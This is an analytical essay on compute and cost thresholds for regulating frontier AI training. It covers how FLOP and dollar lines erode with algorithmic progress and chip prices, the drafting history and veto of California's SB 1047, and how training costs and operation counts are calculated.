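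In November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that some customers were paying up to twice their original rate to renew multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), she also said that rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. Nvidia profits from confidence in its chips, but her account agrees with the independent price data.

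At least one purchase price rose too. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, went from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000. The largest training runs use a much higher class of chip, so this increase is weak evidence about their cost, but it shows that the memory shortage raised prices for buyers as well as renters.

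The market eased in late November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The Information, quotes an executive who said multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell by 8.8% between November 8 and 24. These falls did not necessarily cancel the earlier rise, since a price that rises by 120% and then falls by 40% is still 32% higher than where it started.

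Prices may not have eased for the chips that matter most for large training runs. SpaceX, which rents out AI computing, cut its quotes for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to SemiAnalysis research reported in IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). Elon Musk, its chief executive, then said that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk was defending his own company's prices, but the distinction still matters because a run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands of chips working together, and the price of a small cluster may be a poor guide to what that run costs.

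### How much the choice of unit matters

Over a longer period, shortages and price cuts partly offset each other. The next table uses Epoch AI's average of 1.49 for *p* and the same values of *a* as before, plus *a* = 1, where algorithms do not improve and only hardware prices change.

| Yearly factor *a* | Time to tenfold erosion, FLOP line | Time to tenfold erosion, dollar line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 5.8 years |
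| 3 | 25 months | 18 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 13 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 9 months |

The faster algorithms improve, the less time a legislature gains by setting its threshold in FLOP instead of dollars. A FLOP line takes about seven months longer than a dollar line to erode tenfold if algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, but only about one month longer if it grows 16-fold. In the formula, ln *p* stays at 0.40 while ln *a* rises from 1.10 to 2.77, so cheaper hardware accounts for a smaller share of the total erosion rate.

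For the same reason, the uncertainty about *p* matters much less than the uncertainty about *a*. With *a* at 3, a dollar line erodes tenfold in about 20 months if *p* is 1.36, the low end of Epoch AI's confidence interval, and in about 17 months if *p* is 1.66, the high end. Changing *a* from 3 to 6 shortens that time by about six months.

Suppose a legislature had set two thresholds in mid-2024, one at 10^26 operations and the other at $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million then bought 7.1×10^25 operations. By December 2026, two and a half years later, the FLOP line would have eroded about 16-fold (3^2.5, with *a* at 3). A developer just below it could match a model that would have taken 1.6×10^27 operations in 2024. The dollar line would have eroded about 42-fold (4.47^2.5, with *p* at 1.49). The $100 million would buy 1.9×10^26 operations, equivalent to about 3×10^27 using 2024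 methods.

The developer below the dollar line gained an extra factor of 1.49^2.5, or 2.7, regardless of *a*. If algorithms had improved 16-fold a year, the FLOP line would have eroded about 1,000-fold and the dollar line about 2,800-fold, which is still a 2.7-fold difference. A higher *a* does let a developer below the FLOP line catch up sooner. The FLOP line reaches the dollar line's December 2026 level of erosion 11 months later with *a* at 3, and about four months later with *a* at 16.

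The average *p* does not apply equally to all developers over those two and a half years. For chip buyers, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year until the end of 2025. If it then stayed level through 2026, their dollar line eroded about 44-fold, close to the 42-fold in the example. But a developer who kept renting H100s paid $2.35 an hour in mid-2024 and about $2.74 in October 2026, so its dollar line eroded only about 13-fold, less than the FLOP line. A legal threshold of $100 million could therefore be looser than a FLOP line for one company and stricter for another, even if both used the same algorithms.

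### Two forecasts from 2024

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposed approving frontier models the way US regulators certify aircraft. The proposal relied partly on high training costs, arguing that a regulator would have few models to examine because dangerous capabilities required large investments. The most expensive training run cost about $600,000 in 2017, and by 2024 the most capable models cost more than $100 million. If the trend held, a developer would spend $1 billion on a single model by 2027.

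Spending has grown enough to make a $1 billion training run possible. From December 2026, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing, according to figures cited by IT之家. At that rate, $1 billion covers about ten days of the contract. The contract is for computing in general, so it does not prove that any company has spent $1 billion on one training run.

The forecast concerns frontier models, but reaching a fixed capability has become much cheaper. With *a* at 3 and *p* at 1.49, the cost of matching a $100 million model falls to $1 million in about three years. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, suggests an even faster fall. Its training took an estimated 3.8×10^24 operations, which would cost about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour in BF16.

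That implies a cost about 19 times lower than that of the $100 million models of mid-2024, after some 14 months and for a better model, or a drop of about 12 times per year. The two costs are not strictly comparable, because the $5 million covers only chip time for the estimated operations, not staff or failed experiments. But even at several times that cost, the model would fall far below a $100 million line. A regulator who relied on high training costs to limit how many models it had to examine would miss some capable ones.

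In the other forecast, the CNAS projection by Paul Scharre, larger training runs and better algorithms each contribute a factor of about 1,000 over GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. To reach their factor by 2030, near the middle of the projected period, algorithms would have to improve by about 2.7 times a year. That was a normal estimate in 2024 but is near the bottom of the current range. At 6 times a year, they would reach it in early 2027.

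Hardware prices add relatively little to the erosion of a threshold, but they greatly affect how far the frontier can move, which is the other part of Scharre's projection. If operations per dollar grow by 49% a year for seven years, a dollar buys 16 times as many operations, and spending has to rise only about 60-fold, from $100 million to about $6 billion, to pay for 1,000 times the compute. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the same run would cost $100 billion.

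### Separating cheaper chips from better methods

Many reports that AI is getting cheaper give a single figure, such as the falling price of reaching a certain test score. A regulator who uses such a figure to update a threshold needs to know how much of the fall came from cheaper hardware, because that part should change only a dollar threshold, not a FLOP threshold.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance on standard tests fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Some of that fall came from competition between companies, which cuts profit margins without making the technology more efficient. To remove this effect, they looked at openly available models, which many companies can offer. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year from better algorithms.

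That matches the older estimate of *a*, but it should not count as independent confirmation, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running models, and a training threshold covers only the operations used to make them. The two costs can change by different amounts. For example, a developer can train a small model on much more data than is usual for its size, which makes it cheaper to run but does not reduce its training compute to the same extent. A researcher could still apply the same division to training costs.

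The market in 2026 provides a rough test of how far token prices and hardware prices can diverge. Observer reports Kress's statement that prices for tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for use, had fallen by nearly 60% between May and November. Rents for existing chips were mostly rising over those months, so cheaper rental hours cannot explain this 2.5-fold reduction. Newer chips that produce more tokens an hour probably contributed, along with better software, smaller models and price competition. A legislature that used token prices to measure *p* would have concluded that hardware was getting cheaper while renters were paying more for it.

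### When hardware and algorithms affect each other

Multiplying *a* by *p* treats them as independent. If cheaper chips also speed up algorithmic progress, then falling hardware prices indirectly erode a FLOP line too.

University of Chicago work found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Cheaper chips let a laboratory afford more large experiments, so it may find such advances sooner. A FLOP line does not stop a discovery made above it from spreading to developers below it. Cheaper hardware would then leave unchanged what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do today, as Heim and Koessler argue, but would increase what a model trained with the same number of operations can do next year.

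Suppose that *a* is proportional to the square root of *p*, an invented relationship, since nobody seems to have measured the real one. If *a* is 3 when *p* is 1.49, it drops to about 2.5 when chip prices stop improving, and a FLOP line takes 31 months to erode tenfold instead of 25. The measured values of *a* already include whatever researchers gained from cheaper chips in the past, so the effect needs to be added only in forecasts where *p* moves away from its usual level.

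High rents also give developers a reason to look for methods that use fewer operations, so a chip shortage might speed up some kinds of algorithmic progress while it slows the large experiments. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how long the shortage lasts. A laboratory can rewrite inefficient software within months, but it has to wait for chips to test a new architecture that shows its value only in large training runs.

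Better algorithms also affect hardware prices, because more capable models attract more users, who need more chips. SemiAnalysis considers this demand a main reason rents rose in 2026. Its analysts estimate that AI tools may return 5 to 10 times what they cost, in which case rents could rise much further before customers cut back. Rapid progress in algorithms would then coincide with a low *p*, at least until chipmakers caught up. In such a year, multiplying a high *a* by the usual 1.49 would overstate how fast a dollar line erodes for developers who rent.

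## SB 1047: a cost test joined to a FLOP test

In its final form, California's SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Early drafts had no cost test. They covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models trained with fewer operations that performed as well as a 10^26-operation model would have in 2024. Under that performance test, the number of operations needed for coverage fell as algorithms improved. An amendment in June 2024 replaced it with the cost test, under which the number rose as chips got cheaper, because $100 million bought more operations.

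The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a database copy of the final text, lists mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that kill many people or do at least $500 million in damage, and crimes on a similar scale by a model acting with little human oversight. Developers of covered models would have had to publish a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, also wanted to spare small companies, and most changes to the definition of a covered model served that aim.

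### The early drafts

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, backed by three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The original definition, quoted by the AI blogger Zvi in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. Taken literally, the compute test would have applied only to models trained that year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the phrase was left over from earlier drafting, and Wiener agreed to remove it. The April 8 draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), kept the year only in the part about performance.

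The definition then stayed the same for two months. The April 16 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or enough operations that the model could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" compared with one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison would use benchmarks of general performance.

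This capability-equivalence clause was in effect a threshold in effective compute, with 2024 as the base year. After t years, the smallest training run that the bill would cover is

10^26 ÷ a^t operations

With *a* = 3, the threshold would have fallen to 3.3×10^25 operations by mid-2025 and 1.1×10^25 by mid-2026, while still marking the same level of capability.

The clause would have been hard to apply. Duties began before training, so developers would have had to predict a model's performance in advance. The draft did not name any benchmarks. There was also no obvious model to compare with, because as of mid-2024 no developer had officially reported a training run above 10^26 operations.

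It could also have covered many developers. At $2 per H100-hour in BF16, a run of 1.1×10^25 operations costs about $16 million. If *a* is 16 instead of 3, the threshold in mid-2026 would have been about 3.9×10^23 operations, which cost about $550,000, an amount a well-funded university group could afford.

The early drafts dealt with this through a limited duty exemption, which a developer could claim by showing that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. One way to qualify was to show that the model was no more capable than another that already had the exemption. If the first model at the 2024 level turned out to be harmless, later developers who matched it cheaply could avoid most of the duties. They would still have had to file a certification under penalty of perjury, which is a lot to ask of a small company that is unsure whether its model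 is covered.

### Why Wiener added a cost test

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, the law firm Orrick (2024) reported. On June 5, when the bill was in the Assembly, an amendment removed the capability-equivalence clause. Under the California Legislature's amended text, training had to meet both tests: it had to take more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

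| Version in 2024 | Which models it covered |
|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance |
| April 8 | More than 10^26 operations in any year, or performance similar to or better than that of a 2024 model above 10^26 |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
| June 18, committee proposal | The same, with a state agency able to change the compute figure from 2027; also models fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations |
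| Final text | The same, with fine-tuning also having to cost more than $10 million |

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes the change to two complaints. Critics expected many models to pass 10^26 operations before long, and they feared that the performance clause would catch smaller models over time. The cost test addressed both complaints because a developer who spent less than $100 million on computing would stay outside the bill, however cheap computing became.

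Supporters of the bill were already using the $100 million figure before the amendment. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a supporters' page about the earlier version, said training above 10^26 operations cost over $100 million. The amendment turned that estimate into a legal requirement. Wiener later defended the bill by stressing that it applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) also cited the cost test in arguing that the requirements were "not onerous".

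That committee's amendments made the cost test more important by removing the limited duty exemption, which would have let a developer avoid the duties by showing that its model was harmless. Without the exemption, only the cost and FLOP thresholds in the definition could exclude a developer whose model was large but well behind the leaders.

### The higher of two lines

When a law joins two tests with "and", a model has to pass both before the law applies. The line that matters is therefore the higher one:

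effective line = the larger of 10^26 and $100 million × operations per dollar

If the bill had joined the same two tests with "or", the lower threshold would have determined which models were covered. The table shows both results for an H100 at 40% utilisation.

| Number format and price per hour | Operations for $100 million | Line under "and" | Line under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, $1 | 1.4×10^26 | 1.4×10^26 | 10^26 |
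| BF16, $2 | 7.1×10^25 | 10^26 | 7.1×10^25 |
| FP8, $2 | 1.4×10^26 | 1.4×10^26 | 10^26 |
| FP8, $3 | 9.5×10^25 | 10^26 | 9.5×10^25 |

Under "and", the cost test takes over once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million. Dividing 10^8 dollars by 10^26 operations gives 10^-18 dollars per operation. The break-even price is therefore

price per GPU-hour = operations per GPU-hour × 10^-18 dollars

The break-even price for an H100 is about $1.42 per GPU-hour in BF16 and $2.85 in FP8. Above that price, 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, so the FLOP test decides which models the law covers, while below it the dollar test does. A faster chip has a higher break-even price because it performs more operations per hour. For a B200 at the same utilisation, the price is about $3.24 in BF16 and $6.48 in FP8.

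Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2×10^26 operations on H100s at $2 an hour. In FP8 the run takes 42 million GPU-hours and costs about $84 million. The bill doesn't cover it, even though it is 20% above the FLOP threshold, because an FP8 run at this price reaches the $100 million cost threshold only at about 1.4×10^26 operations. In BF16 the same number of operations takes 84 million GPU-hours and costs about $169 million, so the bill applies, even though the two models might be equally capable.

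The effective line then rises with *p*, the yearly growth in operations per dollar. At a *p* of 1.49, the FP8 line would go from 1.4×10^26 to 2.1×10^26 after one year and 3.2×10^26 after two. The BF16 line would stay at 10^26 for about ten months, until $100 million bought that many operations, and then rise. The joint test erodes by a factor of *a* each year until $100 million buys 10^26 operations, like an ordinary FLOP line, and by *a* × *p* each year after that.

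### How much the change weakened the bill

In July 2024 the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the two figures as similar thresholds, since 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. That was fair at the time, but the argument over the amendment was about what would happen once 10^26 operations no longer cost that amount.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi called the amendment "The Big Flip". He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million that year, partly because Clark's estimate was already about $70 million. After that, he argued, the FLOP threshold would no longer matter, and the bill would become weaker each year, whereas before the amendment it would have become stricter.

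The size of the effect depends on how long the law stays in force. The next table shows the smallest training run that each version would cover. It starts in mid-2024 with H100s at $2 an hour, *a* = 3 and *p* = 1.49.

| Version | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April draft, with the capability-equivalence clause | 10^26 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 |
| FLOP test alone | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
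| Final text, BF16 | 10^26 | 1.1×10^26 | 1.6×10^26 |
| Final text, FP8 | 1.4×10^26 | 2.1×10^26 | 3.2×10^26 |

After two years, the final bill's threshold for training in FP8 is almost 30 times as high as the April draft's. Dropping the capability-equivalence clause accounts for a factor of 9, and the cost test accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.2. A bill that kept only the 10^26 FLOP threshold would also have failed to cover any model that reached the 2024 capability level with less compute than that.

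Actual rents fell and then rose, unlike the smooth path in the table. The bill used cloud prices, so the cost of renting a chip matters more here than the cost of buying one. At the H100 contract prices that SemiAnalysis collected, $100 million would have bought 1.2×10^26 FP8 operations in the second quarter of 2024, 1.7×10^26 in October 2025, and 1.2×10^26 again in March 2026. At the mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, it would have bought barely more than 10^26. In BF16, $100 million never bought 10^26 operations at any of those prices, so the FLOP test would have decided every case.

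Zvi's forecast therefore held for developers who trained in FP8, but not for those who rented H100s and trained in BF16. Newer chips partly supported his view. At the April 2026 composite price of $3.68 an hour for a B200, $100 million bought about 1.8×10^26 operations in FP8, but still only 8.8×10^25 in BF16.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *SB 1047 Is Weakened* thought "mildly weakened" was a better description. The commenter argued that dangerous abilities would probably appear first in frontier models, and that the bill still applied to the companies building those, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Zvi made a similar concession because he expected the largest models to use far more compute than $100 million could buy, so anyone just below the line would be following a developer that the bill already covered.

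This is a good argument for a law meant to reveal new dangers early. If the leading company has to test its model and finds that it can help build a weapon, the government gets a warning. The argument is weaker for preventing harm, because the next developer, who reaches the same ability for $60 million, doesn't have to test anything or protect the model from theft. The commenter accepted that the approach would fail in the long run for this reason. That may happen soon, because with *a* at 3 and *p* at 1.49, the cost of reaching a capability falls from $1 billion to below $100 million in about 18 months.

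### The fine-tuning test

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, raised the question of when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility. The early drafts treated every model as a derivative of the original unless a developer had trained it entirely independently, so a company that released its model's weights might have remained responsible for whatever other people built from them.

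The June 5 amendment shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than 25% of its original training compute. Zvi, who disliked the cost test, welcomed this change. Two weeks later the Assembly committee proposed a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. As a share of the original training compute, that threshold shrinks for larger models, from 30% for a model trained with 10^26 operations to 3% for one trained with 10^27.

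The final text added the $10 million test, again joined to the compute test by "and", but this made almost no difference at 2024 prices. On H100s at $2 an hour, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million in BF16 and $21 million in FP8, so anyone who passed the compute test also passed the cost test. The price of an H100-hour would have had to fall below about 47 cents in BF16, or 95 cents in FP8, before the $10 million figure excluded anyone. With *p* at 1.49, that would have taken almost two years in FP8 and more than three and a half in BF16.

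The dollar threshold still gave startups a limit they could check without knowing anything about FLOP. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* could assure readers that a person who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of compute had no duties as a developer. The dollar threshold would also have protected small companies if the state had later lowered the FLOP threshold.

Adding the cost test seems to have caused a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy should remain a derivative, and the original developer's responsibility, if the fine-tuning falls short of either the compute or the cost threshold. But the final definition of a fine-tuned derivative requires that the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, which can't have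 been the intention. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* treats the original developer as responsible for such a copy.

### What the state could change from 2027

The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. According to the California Legislature's final text, a new Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations before they took effect. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures would continue to apply.

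The agency could set new compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning, but it could not change the cost thresholds of $100 million and $10 million. Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, describes the cost test as a way to exclude small companies, and the Assembly committee reassured readers that only the legislature could change it. Startups would not have to worry that a regulator might later withdraw their protection.

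The cost test also took away most of the agency's power to tighten the law by lowering the compute threshold. The effective threshold is the larger of the agency's figure and the amount of compute that $100 million buys. With H100s at $2 an hour, $100 million buys 1.4×10^26 operations in FP8, so lowering the agency's figure from 10^26 to 10^25 would have no effect. In BF16 it buys 7.1×10^25, so the effective threshold could fall from 10^26 to that level but no further.

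Lowering the compute threshold would not have covered models that cost less than $100 million to train. Training DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp cost about $5 million, and would cost $100 million only if an H100 rented for about $37 an hour. Even if the agency had found that the model could help make biological weapons, it could only have asked the legislature for a new law.

Raising the compute threshold was much easier. If the agency set C at 10^27 operations, the bill would no longer cover a BF16 run that cost $1 billion. The split of powers therefore suited a regulator worried about covering too many models, but it was almost useless to one who wanted to keep a dangerous capability covered as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach it. The capability-equivalence clause had done that automatically.

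### Adjusting the dollar figure for inflation

Starting January 1, 2026, the bill would have raised its dollar figures each year in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. At 3% inflation, the $100 million threshold would have become $103 million in 2026 and about $106.1 million in 2027.

Indexing a dollar threshold to inflation makes it erode slightly faster. Let *i* be the yearly growth factor for consumer prices, and *n* the yearly growth factor for the operations an unadjusted dollar buys. An unindexed threshold erodes by *a* × *n* each year. An indexed threshold also grows by *i*, so it erodes by *a* × *n* × *i*, where *n* × *i* is the growth in operations per inflation-adjusted dollar.

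At Epoch AI's two rates, a $100 million threshold allows 1.45 times as many operations each year if it is unindexed and 1.49 times as many if it is indexed. The indexed threshold allows about 7% more operations than the unindexed one after two and a half years, and about 31% more after ten. This difference is small compared with the possible values of *a*.

Consumer prices mostly reflect rent, food and fuel, not the cost of computing. Indexing the threshold to them makes sense if the threshold is meant to identify companies with a certain amount of money, because $100 million will be worth less in 2036 than it was in 2024. It makes less sense if the threshold is meant to identify models with a certain capability, because that requires the dollar figure to fall and indexing raises it.

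### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024) identified the threshold as a central issue in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate. He described the debate as being over whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

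He had two main objections to the bill's scope. The first was that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. The second was that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether people used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

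The warning about smaller models was that the bill would cover too few of them, a problem the June amendment had made worse by removing a clause from the April draft. That clause would have covered a small model that matched the general performance of a large one from 2024. It would not have addressed Newsom's point about specialised models, because it tested general performance. A model trained only on biological data might do badly on ordinary benchmarks and still help someone design a pathogen. SB 1047 had no equivalent to the separate, much lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for models of that kind.

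Newsom's objection about use is less convincing for the harms the bill addressed. Whether a company deploys a model in a hospital or in a customer-service chatbot matters a great deal for biased or mistaken decisions, but much less for weapons, since someone who wants help with a biological attack can ask a general chatbot or steal the model.

Some of SB 1047's duties also applied too early to depend on a model's actual risk. Developers had to protect a covered model against theft, and be able to shut it down, before they began training it, when there was no model to test. Newsom proposed no replacement for the threshold in his message. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. West Hawaii Today reported that he also announced a study of the risks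 and capabilities of leading models, to be led by several academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li.

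## What counts as the cost of a training run

SB 1047 would have required a developer to calculate the cost of its computing power, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 range from $40 million to more than $100 million, depending on what they measure, while the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Operations are easier to define than costs, but developers and regulators also disagree about which ones to count.

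### Renting and owning the same chips

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of pricing a final training run. The rental method multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud company's price. The ownership method takes the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, and counts only the value they lose during the run, plus electricity.

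To estimate that loss, Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones come out. Their formula for the hardware part is

hardware cost = value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

At the start of the run, a chip loses value at a yearly rate of 0.32. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that loss comes to $1.47 an hour for a chip worth $40,000, including its share of the server and network. If the developer had bought the chip at that price a year before training began, it would be worth about $29,000 and cost $1.07 an hour, so the same run costs less on year-old hardware.

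The table compares the two methods. The rental estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a yearly survey of the field. BLOOM and OPT-175B are open models from 2022, and Grok 4 is a 2025 model from xAI.

| Model | Ownership | Rental | Rental ÷ ownership | Cost according to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $78 million | 2.0 | over $100 million |
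| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | $191 million | 6.4 | none |
| BLOOM | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | 2.5 | about $1.2 million, inferred from its grant |
| OPT-175B | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | 2.1 | $2.0 million |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | $490 million | 1.0 | none |

On average, the rental method gives a cost about twice as high as the ownership method. Cottier and colleagues prefer the ownership method for frontier models because large developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements at lower prices. But neither method reliably matches what developers reported. BLOOM's inferred cost falls between the two estimates, while OPT-175B's is above both.

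The choice of method even changes which model was more expensive. GPT-4 cost more than Gemini Ultra by the ownership method, but Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4 by the rental method. Gemini Ultra would be far below a $100 million threshold by the ownership method and at almost twice the threshold by the rental method.

Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs, which have no purchase price because Google designs them for itself and does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a comparable chip would have sold for about $12,100 on the open market. They used a figure in between, about $5,200. They consider their ownership estimates for models trained on TPUs accurate only to within a factor of about five.

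Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million by both methods. The two figures probably matched because rents, at about $2 an hour, had fallen close to the cost of owning the chip. If so, the rent increases of 2026 will have made the two estimates differ again. Epoch AI warns that its chip-hour estimate is based largely on vague public statements from xAI.

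All these estimates leave out the experiments that come before a final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. Hardware for all of GPT-4's development cost about $90 million. Across the four models they broke down this way, hardware made up 47% to 64% of total development cost, and most of the rest went to research staff. If GPT-4 was within that range, its development cost $140 million to $190 million in total. SB 1047 counted only the cost of the computing power used for training, which excluded staff, but a legislature that wanted to measure a developer's resources could reasonably include them.

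### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In its technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek (2024) calculated the best-known training cost of recent years by multiplying the hours its H800 chips had run by an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
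|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that its total for V3 excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on the model's design and data. The total also excludes staff costs. If the multiplier from Cottier and colleagues applies, all the computing for V3 cost between $7 million and $22 million, though they derived that multiplier from older Western models.

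DeepSeek also described the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, so $2 an hour is a hypothetical rent. If each chip had cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, the cluster would have cost $82 million to buy, but the run would have used up only about $4 million of its value. Both figures are compatible with the $5.6 million. The $4 million and $5.6 million figures are better estimates of the cost of repeating the final run, while the purchase price is a better guide to how much money a newcomer would need.

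Training V3 took about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The total is six operations for each of those 37 billion parameters, multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek used FP8 for much of V3's training, but achieved lower utilisation than cost estimates usually assume. During pre-training, each chip performed about 1.2×10^18 operations an hour, which is 35% of its peak speed in BF16 but only 17% in FP8. At that rate and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million, compared with $70 million under the standard assumption of 40% utilisation in FP8. Other developers may do better, because DeepSeek kept some steps in higher precision and its chips had slow connections. Still, switching to FP8 can save much less than half the cost, and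 the cost test in SB 1047 would not have excluded a 10^26 run as inefficient as this one.

### An average market price

SB 1047 avoided the choice between owning and renting by using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as reasonably assessed by the developer. Unlike a rule based on actual spending, this doesn't favour companies that own or design their chips, mostly the largest ones. Google, for example, would have to value its TPUs at what a customer pays.

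The bill didn't specify a chip, a contract length or a region, and each affects the calculated cost. At mid-October 2026 H100 prices, a run of 10^26 operations in FP8 at 40% utilisation costs $96 million at the transaction price of $2.74 an hour, and $124 million at the median advertised price of $3.53. A developer who wanted to avoid being covered by the law would use the transaction price, and a regulator would find it hard to call that unreasonable.

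Long contracts are usually cheaper than hourly rental. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that developers could negotiate prices well below the public list. By default, they used the public price for a three-year commitment, even for runs that last a few months, because it was closest to what a developer would be quoted. That is sensible for research, but a developer who did the same under SB 1047 would be using the price of a contract it might never sign. The developer would also have to choose which region's price to use, because electricity costs and chip supply vary by region.

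Some developers train on chips that nobody rents out, so they would have to choose a substitute chip and use its rental price. At BF16 speeds, 40% utilisation and spring 2026 rental prices, a run of 8×10^25 operations costs about $157 million if priced on H100s and $91 million if priced on the newer B200s. The B200 may be the fairer comparison for a new chip, but again the developer makes the choice. A law could remove most of this freedom by naming a reference chip and a published price, but the dollar threshold would then be close to a FLOP threshold that moves with rental prices.

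Fixing the price at the start of training also matters when rents change quickly. A developer who began a run of 50 million H100-hours in October 2025, at $1.70 an hour, could record a cost of $85 million. The same run begun in March 2026, at $2.35 an hour, would have cost $118 million. It isn't always obvious when training starts, since developers often continue training a model they began much earlier.

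### What counts as an operation

A FLOP threshold needs no prices, but calculating the FLOP still involves choices. For a mixture-of-experts model, a regulator might mistakenly count all the parameters instead of only those the model uses for each token. For V3, that would give 6×10^25 operations, which is 18 times too many and well above the EU's threshold. Anyone who knows the model's design can correct this error.

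Other differences are harder to settle. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results during training and recompute them when needed. If they do this for the whole model, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. A count of the operations the chips performed would then be a third higher than one based on the model's design, with no gain in capability.

A FLOP threshold counts floating-point operations equally, even though some use less precise number formats than others. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so arithmetic on it loses detail that a 16-bit format would keep. A developer who moves to a smaller format can run more operations for the same money, but the model may not improve as much as the higher count suggests. Legal thresholds also differ in which formats they cover. Executive Order 14110 counted both integer and floating-point operations,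 while Article 51 of the EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations and, read literally, would omit any training done in integer formats.

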